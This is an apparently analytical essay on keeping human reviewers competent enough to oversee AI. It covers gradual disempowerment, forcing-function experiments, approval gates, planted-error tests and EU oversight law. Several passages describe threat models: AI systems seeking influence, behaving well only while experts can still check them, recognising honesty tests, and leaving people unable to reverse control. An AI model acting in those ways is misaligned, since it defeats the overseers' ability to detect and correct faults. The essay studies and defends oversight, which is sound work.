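Christiano gives two reasons in the interview. If AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, a company or country that gives it up has no comparable alternative and bears the disadvantage alone. And if the AI systems have been working against people's interests, they may by then control what people would need to replace them. He imagines a world with 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems of roughly human ability, in which almost everyone doing anything would oppose the change.

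In his default picture, a very rich person gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever happens, and can't discover what is going on or whom to hold accountable. He doesn't expect a battle in most cases.

Taking back control from AI systems can become too expensive even if none of them resists. Aghion and Tirole describe contingent delegation, in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can pay to overrule him afterwards. She will do so only if his mistake would cost her more. Say an AI system runs a city's traffic, and the city could take back control for $10 million by rehiring retired engineers. It would do so to fix a $50 million fault but not a $3 million one. If the engineers have since died and training a new team would cost $80 million, the city will tolerate the $50 million fault too. It still has the right to take back control, but fewer faults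 are serious enough to justify the expense.

The city might instead replace the faulty system with a rival's, much as companies change software suppliers. Reversal would then be fairly easy and wouldn't require anyone to relearn traffic engineering, but someone would have to know that the rival system lacked the same fault.

### Lost understanding and lost leverage

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "gradual disempowerment" for people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of small improvements in AI. This could happen without any AI system planning it. Most of their argument is about the influence people have because others need them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. If AI systems do most of the work, people can no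 longer achieve much by striking, and a government funded by AI profits may neglect its citizens, as some governments funded by oil revenue do.

People could lose this leverage while understanding perfectly well what was happening. They could also keep it and lose their understanding.

| | People have leverage | People have little leverage |
|---|---|---|
| They understand what AI systems are doing | They can notice faults and force a correction | They can see what is wrong but can't change it |
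| They don't understand | They can force changes, but may choose the wrong ones | They can do neither |

Christiano's badly aimed popular movements belong in the lower left. Kulveit and colleagues also describe lost understanding, but say less about it. They suggest that financial markets might move too fast for people to follow, and AI-drafted laws might become too complicated to use without AI help. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Elections and oversight boards would continue, but any review of an AI system's decision might depend on more AI.

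Keeping people competent would therefore not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Giving everyone an income would not preserve their judgement either, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could weaken citizens' leverage over the state, because they would depend on the government for money instead of funding it.

In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said he expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT, and thinks they will at first represent voters better as a result. He also expects candidates to promise human oversight and then fail to deliver it because competition leaves them no room to do so. In that case, voters see the problem but lack the leverage to solve it. His clearest example of lost understanding is a "useless head of state" in charge of a machine economy they don't understand. Even there, his main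 fear is that people's property rights might no longer hold in an economy that doesn't need people.

Duvenaud estimated a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Christiano was far less pessimistic, but they were estimating slightly different things, and both figures are personal judgements.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios all assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Progress might be interrupted if lost understanding led to expensive failures, because customers and governments could become unwilling to delegate more. Kulveit and colleagues answer that anyone who holds back will fall behind. This is convincing if the failure affects one company or country, but less convincing if it frightens all of them at once.

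### Voters, ministers and officials

One view is that a chain of AI systems is nothing new, because societies already delegate to people whose work they can't judge. Voters elect a parliament, parliament supports ministers, ministers instruct officials, and officials hire engineers. A health minister may never have treated a patient and has little real authority over most of what her department does, yet such governments often work tolerably well.

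Yao accepts the comparison, but with a condition. Citizens can delegate lawmaking and still govern themselves because journalists investigate, opposition parties criticise, courts hear complaints, and schools produce people who can follow an argument. Few of these people need to be experts in everything the government does. For AI, Yao's condition is that some people can build the systems, others can interpret them, those affected can challenge them, and institutions can revise them.

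Political rivalry saves voters much of the work of checking ministers, because opposition parties have a reason to look for ministers' mistakes and explain them simply. But watchdogs that all relied on the same AI system would share its blind spots, like the AI reviewers described earlier, even though they would still look independent to the public.

The comparison therefore requires watchdogs that have some competence of their own, or at least use AI systems with different blind spots. Voters can check some of this without expertise, such as which systems the watchdogs use and whether they ever contradict the government. But when a watchdog reports no faults, voters can't tell whether there are none or whether it can no longer find them.

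Human officials also differ from AI systems in that they have to live under the laws they administer and can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this sort of discretion has done much to keep states responsive. They also doubt that institutions will automatically restrain one another, since influence runs both ways. Governments regulate tobacco companies, for example, but the companies also spent decades shaping government policy and public attitudes.

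AI systems may be easier to oversee than human officials in some respects. An auditor could give copies of one system the same benefit claim 1,000 times, changing only the applicant's name, which nobody could do with a human official. This test might expose unfair treatment more reliably than any inspection of an ordinary office, but someone would still have to think of running it.

### Advisers that people can trust

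AI advice could improve public judgement. A voter could ask an AI how a 300-page bill would affect her pension, and a backbench politician could get analysis that only ministers can get today. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for using AI to support public discussion. The experiments in which AI debates made human judges more accurate give this some support.

The same paper warns that people who let AI systems form their opinions may become worse at reasoning for themselves. If an AI system produces an agreement without human discussion, citizens miss what they would have learned by reaching it themselves, and they may not feel bound by it.

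Advice can improve oversight only if people know which advisers to trust. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, but a bad adviser can supply both. A record of predictions is a better test because anyone can check it. People don't need to understand economics to see that an adviser has forecast inflation accurately for ten years. But an adviser can also build a good record by luck. If 1,000 advisers guess at random on ten yes-or-no questions, about one of them will get all ten right.

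An adviser's good track record covers only questions whose answers have become known. It can't show whether the adviser is right about a safety system that nobody will need for 30 years. People would have to assume that an adviser who is reliable on questions they can check is also reliable on questions they can't, and testing that assumption takes some of the competence the adviser was supposed to replace.

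### Competence until AI systems have earned trust

Humans may need to remain competent to judge AI systems only for a limited time. Experts would examine the systems thoroughly while they still could, and once people had good reason to trust the systems, they could let that expertise lapse, as they did with the skill of using logarithm tables. Shulman's expectation that fairly reliable AI systems will help build more reliable ones fits this view.

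Examining AI systems before human expertise is lost has the great advantage that competent people would do it. But the resulting trust has to remain justified each time the systems are replaced. If each new generation has a 99% chance of being as trustworthy as the last, the chance that this holds for 50 generations is about 61%. If people could still notice and repair half the failures, it would be about 78%. With a 99.9% chance at each step, it would be 95% without human experts and 98% with them, so there would be much less reason to keep them. Nobody yet knows which figure is closer to the truth, and finding out would require competent people.

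A system might also behave well to earn trust, but only while experts can check it, as the influence-seeking systems in Christiano's account do. Examining such a system before people lose their skill can't show how it will behave afterwards.

### Competence only about values

A more modest position is that people only need to stay competent at deciding what they want. For example, they would decide how much pollution to accept in return for cheaper energy and leave the engineering to AI systems.

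Values are often difficult to separate from facts. A voter who cares about jobs and clean rivers can't say whether she supports a new factory until she knows what it will discharge and how many people it will employ. If an AI system picks three of 20 possible sites to show her, it has already made part of the decision.

People's values may also change over years of conversation with AI systems. Christiano told Filan that a society which takes a bad path will by then be happy with the result, and no outsider will be there to tell it to try again. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, worries about "value lock-in", where AI systems permanently adopt a version of human values that people would reject if they understood their own values better.

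People could check for some of this without technical knowledge. Researchers could randomly assign citizens to advisers from different companies, or to none, and compare what they conclude about the same factory. Large differences between the companies' users would suggest that at least one adviser was steering people. A difference between people with and without advisers would be harder to interpret, because the advice might have made people better informed. Comparing the companies' users would not reveal steering if all the advisers steered people the same way.

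### Had public reasoning already declined?

Public reasoning may have weakened before anyone delegated much to AI. In an international survey of adult skills, 28% of Americans scored at the two lowest levels of literacy in 2023, up from 19% in 2017. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most Americans disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. These findings suggest that Kulveit and colleagues may be too optimistic in assuming that today's institutions serve people fairly well. Citizens who already struggle to follow public affairs might delegate to AI sooner and be less likely to notice problems.

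The literacy figures are worrying, but they are stronger evidence about voters than about the experts who check AI systems, because the share of adults at the highest levels stayed roughly stable. Gilens and Page's finding is about whose wishes influence policy, so it is evidence that voters have little leverage more than that they reason poorly. Low literacy also makes AI advice more attractive, because even a mediocre adviser could help someone who would otherwise understand very little of a proposed law.

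### Four possible outcomes

Writers who worry about losing oversight of AI systems have different outcomes in mind, some much worse than others. A government that uses an AI system to pay sickness benefits could experience any of them.

| Outcome | Example | Main premises | Can people recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected error | The system underpays people with a rare illness for years, and nobody notices | 2, 4 and 5 | Yes, once somebody notices |
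| Dependence | Officials know about the fault but can't pay anyone without the system | 1, 3 and 6 | Slowly, by training staff or finding another system |
| Drift in values | After decades of AI advice, voters no longer mind that these people go short | 4 and 5 | Only if they come to want to |
| Permanent loss of control | The government orders full payment, nothing happens, and people never regain the means to enforce the order | All six | No |

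Undetected errors are already common, and AI systems could make them more or less frequent. Dependence isn't always harmful. Hospitals depend on electricity, but they have generators and can tell immediately when the power fails. An official who depends on an AI system to find its own mistakes gets no such warning when the system misses one.

Drift in values is the hardest kind to assess, because people's values also change for good reasons. Most people today are glad that their ancestors' views on slavery did not last. A change is more suspect if it suits whoever controls the AI advisers, or if people would reject it after hearing the arguments against it.

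*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it, so dependence or a temporary loss of control doesn't qualify. A country that had forgotten how to run its benefits office but could relearn in ten years would be badly off, but not permanently disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues add that people who lose influence might stay rich (relative disempowerment) or might struggle to meet even basic needs (absolute disempowerment).

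The outcome could also differ between countries. Shulman can imagine AI systems taking over the United States and China while Japan's remain under human control. People in Japan might then understand what had happened elsewhere, but they would probably have little power to reverse it.

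## What could keep human judges competent?

Regular work without AI is probably the most direct way to keep people competent, but it is expensive and nobody knows how much of it they need. Changing how the AI's work is presented to reviewers has had mixed results in experiments. Employers can measure whether reviewers still catch faults, at least where reviewers make many similar decisions. Laws that require human oversight have so far done little to ensure that the people doing it are competent.

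Mitchell and colleagues give the fullest list of measures, which covers friction at the moment of decision, limits on which decisions reach a person, monitoring of reviewers, training, scheduling and job design. They argue that no single measure is enough. Much of the list comes from research on earlier kinds of automation, and a few items are their own proposals.

### Regular work without AI

Since 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration has advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar practice for other work, as does the World Economic Forum article. For example, a lawyer who normally reviews contracts drafted by AI would regularly draft some herself.

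To stay able to judge an AI system's contracts, a lawyer would need to practise deciding what a contract needs to cover, as well as writing it. The airline pilots in the simulator study could still fly by hand fairly well, but had trouble working out where they were and what came next. A lawyer who fills in a contract from an AI system's outline is practising the equivalent of hand-flying, because the outline already sets out what the contract needs to cover.

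Neither source gives a figure for how much practice is enough, and the right amount depends heavily on how quickly people forget. In the model by Huang and Vishnoi, an employer can prevent the spiral of lost skill by fixing the share of work that people delegate. Rearranging their formula gives the largest share, p, that people can delegate while keeping their skill at θ:

p = (1 − θ) / (1 − θ + Δ·θ),

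where Δ is again the strength of forgetting relative to learning. To keep skill at 0.8 when Δ = 2, people can delegate only 11% of their work, which would leave little reason to use AI. When Δ = 0.1 they can delegate 71%, and when Δ = 0.02, 93%. Nobody has measured Δ for a real profession, so the model can't tell an employer whether a lawyer needs two days of unaided work a month or four days a week.

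Tomašev and colleagues suggest building practice into the software that assigns work. The software would occasionally give a person a task that an AI system could do more cheaply. For junior staff, it would track each person's progress and choose tasks slightly beyond what they can do. An AI system would supply a template or partial solution at first, then help less as the person improved.

Tomašev and colleagues report no trial of this proposal. It would also let an AI system choose what its future overseers learn, a risk that an employer could reduce by assigning some of the practice tasks at random.

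A client may also receive worse work when a person does a task for practice. To avoid this, the AI system could do the same task in parallel, and the person could compare the two versions after finishing. The client would get the better version, and the comparison would give the person feedback that approvers often lack. But the employer would still pay for all of the person's time.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

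Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. This is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, they chose as follows:

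| | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose the right ingredient to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the suggestion immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Used a forcing function | 48% | 27% |
| Had no AI | n/a | 49% |

The forcing functions recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. They also preserved the overall benefit of the AI. Over all the meals, both groups with AI chose the right ingredient about 57% of the time, compared with 42% for people without it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a short wait.

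Participants found the forcing functions more complex and liked them slightly less, although the difference in liking could be due to chance. More worryingly, people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its review software by user satisfaction might therefore choose the version that lets the most faults through.

Later results are less encouraging. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had made their own estimates moved, on average, about halfway towards the AI's. They did so whether or not it made them more accurate, and moved further under time pressure. Averaging two estimates can be sensible, but having their own estimate did not enable the experts to tell good advice from bad. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced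 into psychiatric assessments of violence risk.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) report the experiment that most closely resembles approving an agent's work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review AI-written plans for five writing tasks, along with the resulting drafts. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. One group first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

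The group asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and the group asked about changed steps missed the most, but neither differed significantly from the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the group asked about assumptions was less accurate than the control group (odds ratio 0.45). Ghosh and colleagues still recommend questions about assumptions, but these results are too inconsistent to support that advice. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, though it brought no detectable improvement. One participant said the questions about changed steps "interrupted my thought process".

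Deciding first also takes a lot of work when the piece is long, since forming a full view of a market study means doing much of the study. A reviewer could instead write down the result they expect and the evidence that would change their mind. Employers may gain more by making the work easier to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. Linking each figure in a report to its data might therefore help more than adding another on-screen question for the reviewer.

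### Gates before consequential actions

A gate stops an agent until a person has verified its next step. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using gates for consequential actions and, if possible, giving the person several options to choose from instead of one to accept or reject. For other work, the agent could finish a whole unit and then show the reviewer all its changes at once. Software could check anything that needs no judgement.

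The main advantage of fewer approval requests is more time for each one. A reviewer who has two hours a day for approvals can spend 36 seconds on each of 200 requests, or 15 minutes on each of eight. The evidence that people use the extra time well is indirect. For example, Claude Code users reject plans more readily than individual commands.

Whoever sets up the gates has to know in advance which actions matter. A charity might put gates on payments and file deletions, but neither gate would have stopped the agent that searched death notices for potential donors.

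Reviewers can also learn to pass a required check without thinking. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, describe how people start to give stock answers when software repeatedly asks for reasons. They consider this a rational response to employers who reward speed. They recommend asking rarely, making each question specific to the case, and treating time spent on checking as productive work.

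### How many planted errors does it take?

Planted errors show directly whether reviewers still catch faults. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses them should take a break, move to other work or retrain. They give no trial results or sample sizes, but standard statistics can supply the numbers. To detect a change in hit rate from h₁ to h₂, an employer needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)²

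planted errors in each of the two periods. The 1.96 keeps the chance of reporting a change that hasn't happened at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that has. For a fall from 80% to 60%, this gives 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04 ≈ 78, or about 80.

| Fall in hit rate | Planted errors needed in each period |
|---|---|
| From 80% to 40% | About 20 |
| From 80% to 60% | About 80 |
| From 80% to 70% | About 290 |

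Planted errors are a poor way to monitor rare, high-stakes decisions, where lost judgement could do the most harm, because it takes too long to collect enough results. If a reviewer checks 40 items a day and one in 50 is a planted error, she will see 80 planted errors in 100 working days. Her employer therefore needs about five months to establish her usual hit rate and another five to confirm that it has fallen to 60%. A hospital board that approves ten major projects a year would take eight years to see 80 fake proposals, even if it received one for every real proposal.

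An employer can get an answer sooner by pooling reviewers' results. Twenty people who each see four planted errors produce 80 results, enough to show a large fall in the group's average but not whose judgement has declined. Another option is an announced exercise in which the hospital board spends several days reviewing old proposals, some of them altered. People try harder when they know they are being tested, so the exercise measures their skill better than it measures their everyday attention.

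Comparing a reviewer's results in exercises and in ordinary work can help to identify the problem. A reviewer who catches 80% of faults in an exercise but only 50% in ordinary work probably needs more rest or fewer items. One who catches 50% in both has probably lost the skill or never had it. Both tests also need items without faults, to measure the false-alarm rate.

To test reviewers with planted errors, somebody has to invent convincing ones, keep track of them and make sure that none reaches a customer. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may use the results for other purposes, such as performance appraisals. Reviewers might also learn to recognise planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Checking existing records takes less work and can reveal warning signs, such as a reviewer who spends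 less time on each item or no longer asks for more information when the stakes are higher. These signs are only a reason to investigate, since the AI may have improved.

Planted errors could also help settle whether reviewers need special protection at all. Some people expect users to adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. The difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people can't adapt. If people who only approve AI's work kept catching planted errors at the same rate for several years, that would be strong evidence that they can.

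### Rotation, incentives and independent teams

Employers can give reviewers breaks, divide long tasks into shifts and rotate people between jobs. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also rotating them between AI-assisted and unaided versions of the same work. Breaks should help with tiredness but can't restore a lost skill, whereas a period of unaided work might.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that nobody should review work if they gain from its approval. At the software company whose engineers had a goal of doubling their merged pull requests, strict reviewers would have made that goal harder to reach. Independent reviewers don't have that conflict, but they cost more and may know less about the project.

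Paying reviewers for accuracy seems to help only partly. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to answer 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When they were paid for accuracy, the figures were 39% without advice and 7% with it. Payment also made people more likely to override the AI. A bonus might therefore make reviewers more careful but still too willing to judge cases they should pass to someone else.

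A more expensive measure is to keep a team that still does the work from scratch. Suppose a bank with 200 analysts assigns ten of them, or 5%, to repeat a random sample of the AI systems' analyses without seeing the results. Comparing the two sets of results would reveal unexpected faults, and the bank would have people who could take over if the systems failed. If analysts took three-month turns on the team, 40 would serve each year, so each would return only once every five years. A team of 25, or an eighth of the analysts, would bring everyone back every two years. Nobody knows whether either interval is short enough to preserve the analysts' judgement.

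### A minimum level of understanding

Lin and colleagues use the term Cognitive Integrity Threshold for the minimum an overseer has to understand for oversight to be meaningful. They define it separately for each field, role and use of AI. It has three parts, and strength in one can't make up for weakness in another.

| Capacity | What the overseer can do | Example for someone overseeing AI-written software |
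|---|---|---|
| Verification | Find unsupported steps and contradictions | Notice that a test would pass even if the program failed |
| Reconstruction | Rebuild the reasoning without the AI's summary, under time pressure | Trace an outage back to the assumption that caused it |
| Boundary awareness | Recognise when work should stop or go to someone else | Refuse to release a change because nobody knows what it will do to customer data |

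Human judges don't need to be able to do the whole job unaided. A programmer, for example, doesn't need to remember the exact syntax of a language but must understand how the program could fail. Judging the work is harder to separate from doing it in medicine. Lin and colleagues say that doctors would not have to diagnose patients without AI, but one of the tests they suggest is listing the possible diagnoses unaided, which is a large part of diagnosing a patient.

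Lin and colleagues want people to take such tests without AI help, to check whether an overseer can still reason when the AI is wrong or unavailable. Their other suggestions include finding a bug planted in a program and reviewing a medical chart that contains deliberate errors. These are sensible tests, but they give no pass mark and do not show that people who pass oversee AI better. They also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, but they support this with reasoning and no measurements. If oversight declines gradually instead, any pass mark will be somewhat arbitrary.

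An employer could set a minimum hit rate for reviewers by deciding how much loss to accept. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 items, 50 are faulty, and each missed fault costs $2,000. To keep losses to $30,000 or less, they can miss no more than 15 faults, so they must catch at least 70% of them. If a reviewer catches 64 of 80 planted errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 87%, so a test of that length can only just confirm that she meets the minimum.

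Lin and colleagues say that if overseers fall short, the organisation should redesign how they work with the AI, ask less of them, or give the responsibility to someone more capable. It should not hold people accountable for work it has left them unable to check.

### What EU law requires

According to the World Economic Forum article, Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires AI literacy, and Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Mitchell and colleagues write that overseers under Article 14 should be able to notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, intervene, and interpret, override or disregard the system's output.

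Article 14 doesn't specify how to test whether a particular overseer can do these things. AI literacy isn't enough, because a recruiter may know a lot about how AI systems fail and still be unable to tell which of two engineers is better. The World Economic Forum article argues that the law should require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system. It notes that European data protection law already partly does this. Where that law restricts fully automated decisions about people, regulators say that a human reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and enough knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

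An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 also delayed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Regulators could use the time to develop tests of competence, but reviewers may get out of practice before the duties apply.

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people generally can't do the checking that oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems. An agency can justify adopting a controversial algorithm by saying that an official will review its decisions, then blame the official when the algorithm fails.

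Suppose officials wrongly reject 300 of every 10,000 benefit claims. An algorithm would wrongly reject 500, and an official reviewing its decisions would correct 100 of those errors. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, requiring a reviewer reduces the errors from 500 to 400. But if the agency adopts the algorithm only because the reviewer makes it seem acceptable, the requirement raises the errors from 300 to 400. Whether the requirement protects or harms people therefore depends on what the agency would have done without it.

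Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. Tests with planted errors could provide some of that evidence. This would slow down useful systems as well as harmful ones, but it has the advantage of putting the burden of proof on the agency instead of the reviewer.

### Who would pay when rivals do not?

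Having analysts practice without AI can put a company at a large cost disadvantage. Suppose an AI system writes a report for $50 and an analyst writes one for $1,000. A company that produces 1,000 reports pays $50,000 if AI writes them all and $97,500 if analysts write just 5%. If the price of an AI report falls to $10, those totals become $10,000 and $59,500. As AI gets cheaper, a rival that skips this practice can undercut the company more easily.

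Some measures are cheap enough for a company to adopt alone, such as planting errors or no longer tying reviewers' bonuses to the number of approvals. For expensive ones, companies need some assurance that their rivals will pay too. Tomašev and colleagues propose "safety floors", which are mandatory checks for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions. Regulators could similarly require anyone who approves certain work to practice it without AI help for a minimum number of hours. Professional bodies could do the same for their members.

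Customers would then pay through higher prices. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury if only some customers can afford carefully checked work, so they want a basic level of reliability for everyone. The public also benefits from competent judges, so governments could pay for some of the practice, as Medicare pays for part of hospital doctors' training in the United States. These measures would not solve the problem between rival countries.

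### If AI far exceeds every human expert

Most of these measures assume that a well-trained, attentive person could find the faults. If AI systems become much better than every human expert, some measures will lose most of their value.

| Measure | What it could still do |
|---|---|
| Unaided practice | Keep people able to run essential services at a human standard if AI systems fail |
| Deciding first | Very little, because the reviewer's own answer would usually be worse than the AI's |
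| Gates and limits on permissions | Delay or prevent an action even if nobody fully understands it |
| Planted errors | Test whether reviewers catch faults that people can recognise, but not subtler ones |
| Separating reviewers from those who gain | Remove one reason to approve bad work |

The most durable measures require little expertise in the work being judged. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving agents tasks they can't complete, such as summarising a file that someone has deliberately deleted. The person who deleted it knows that an honest agent will report the file missing, however capable the agent is. The test would be less useful if the agent recognised it as a test.

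The advice to give responsibility to someone more capable also fails if no human is capable enough. People could then rely on machine-checked proofs and AI reviewers, but they would need a way to decide whether to trust those.

Some people argue that better alignment will eventually make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated this. If the optimists are right, the burden of unaided practice and testing will at least be temporary.
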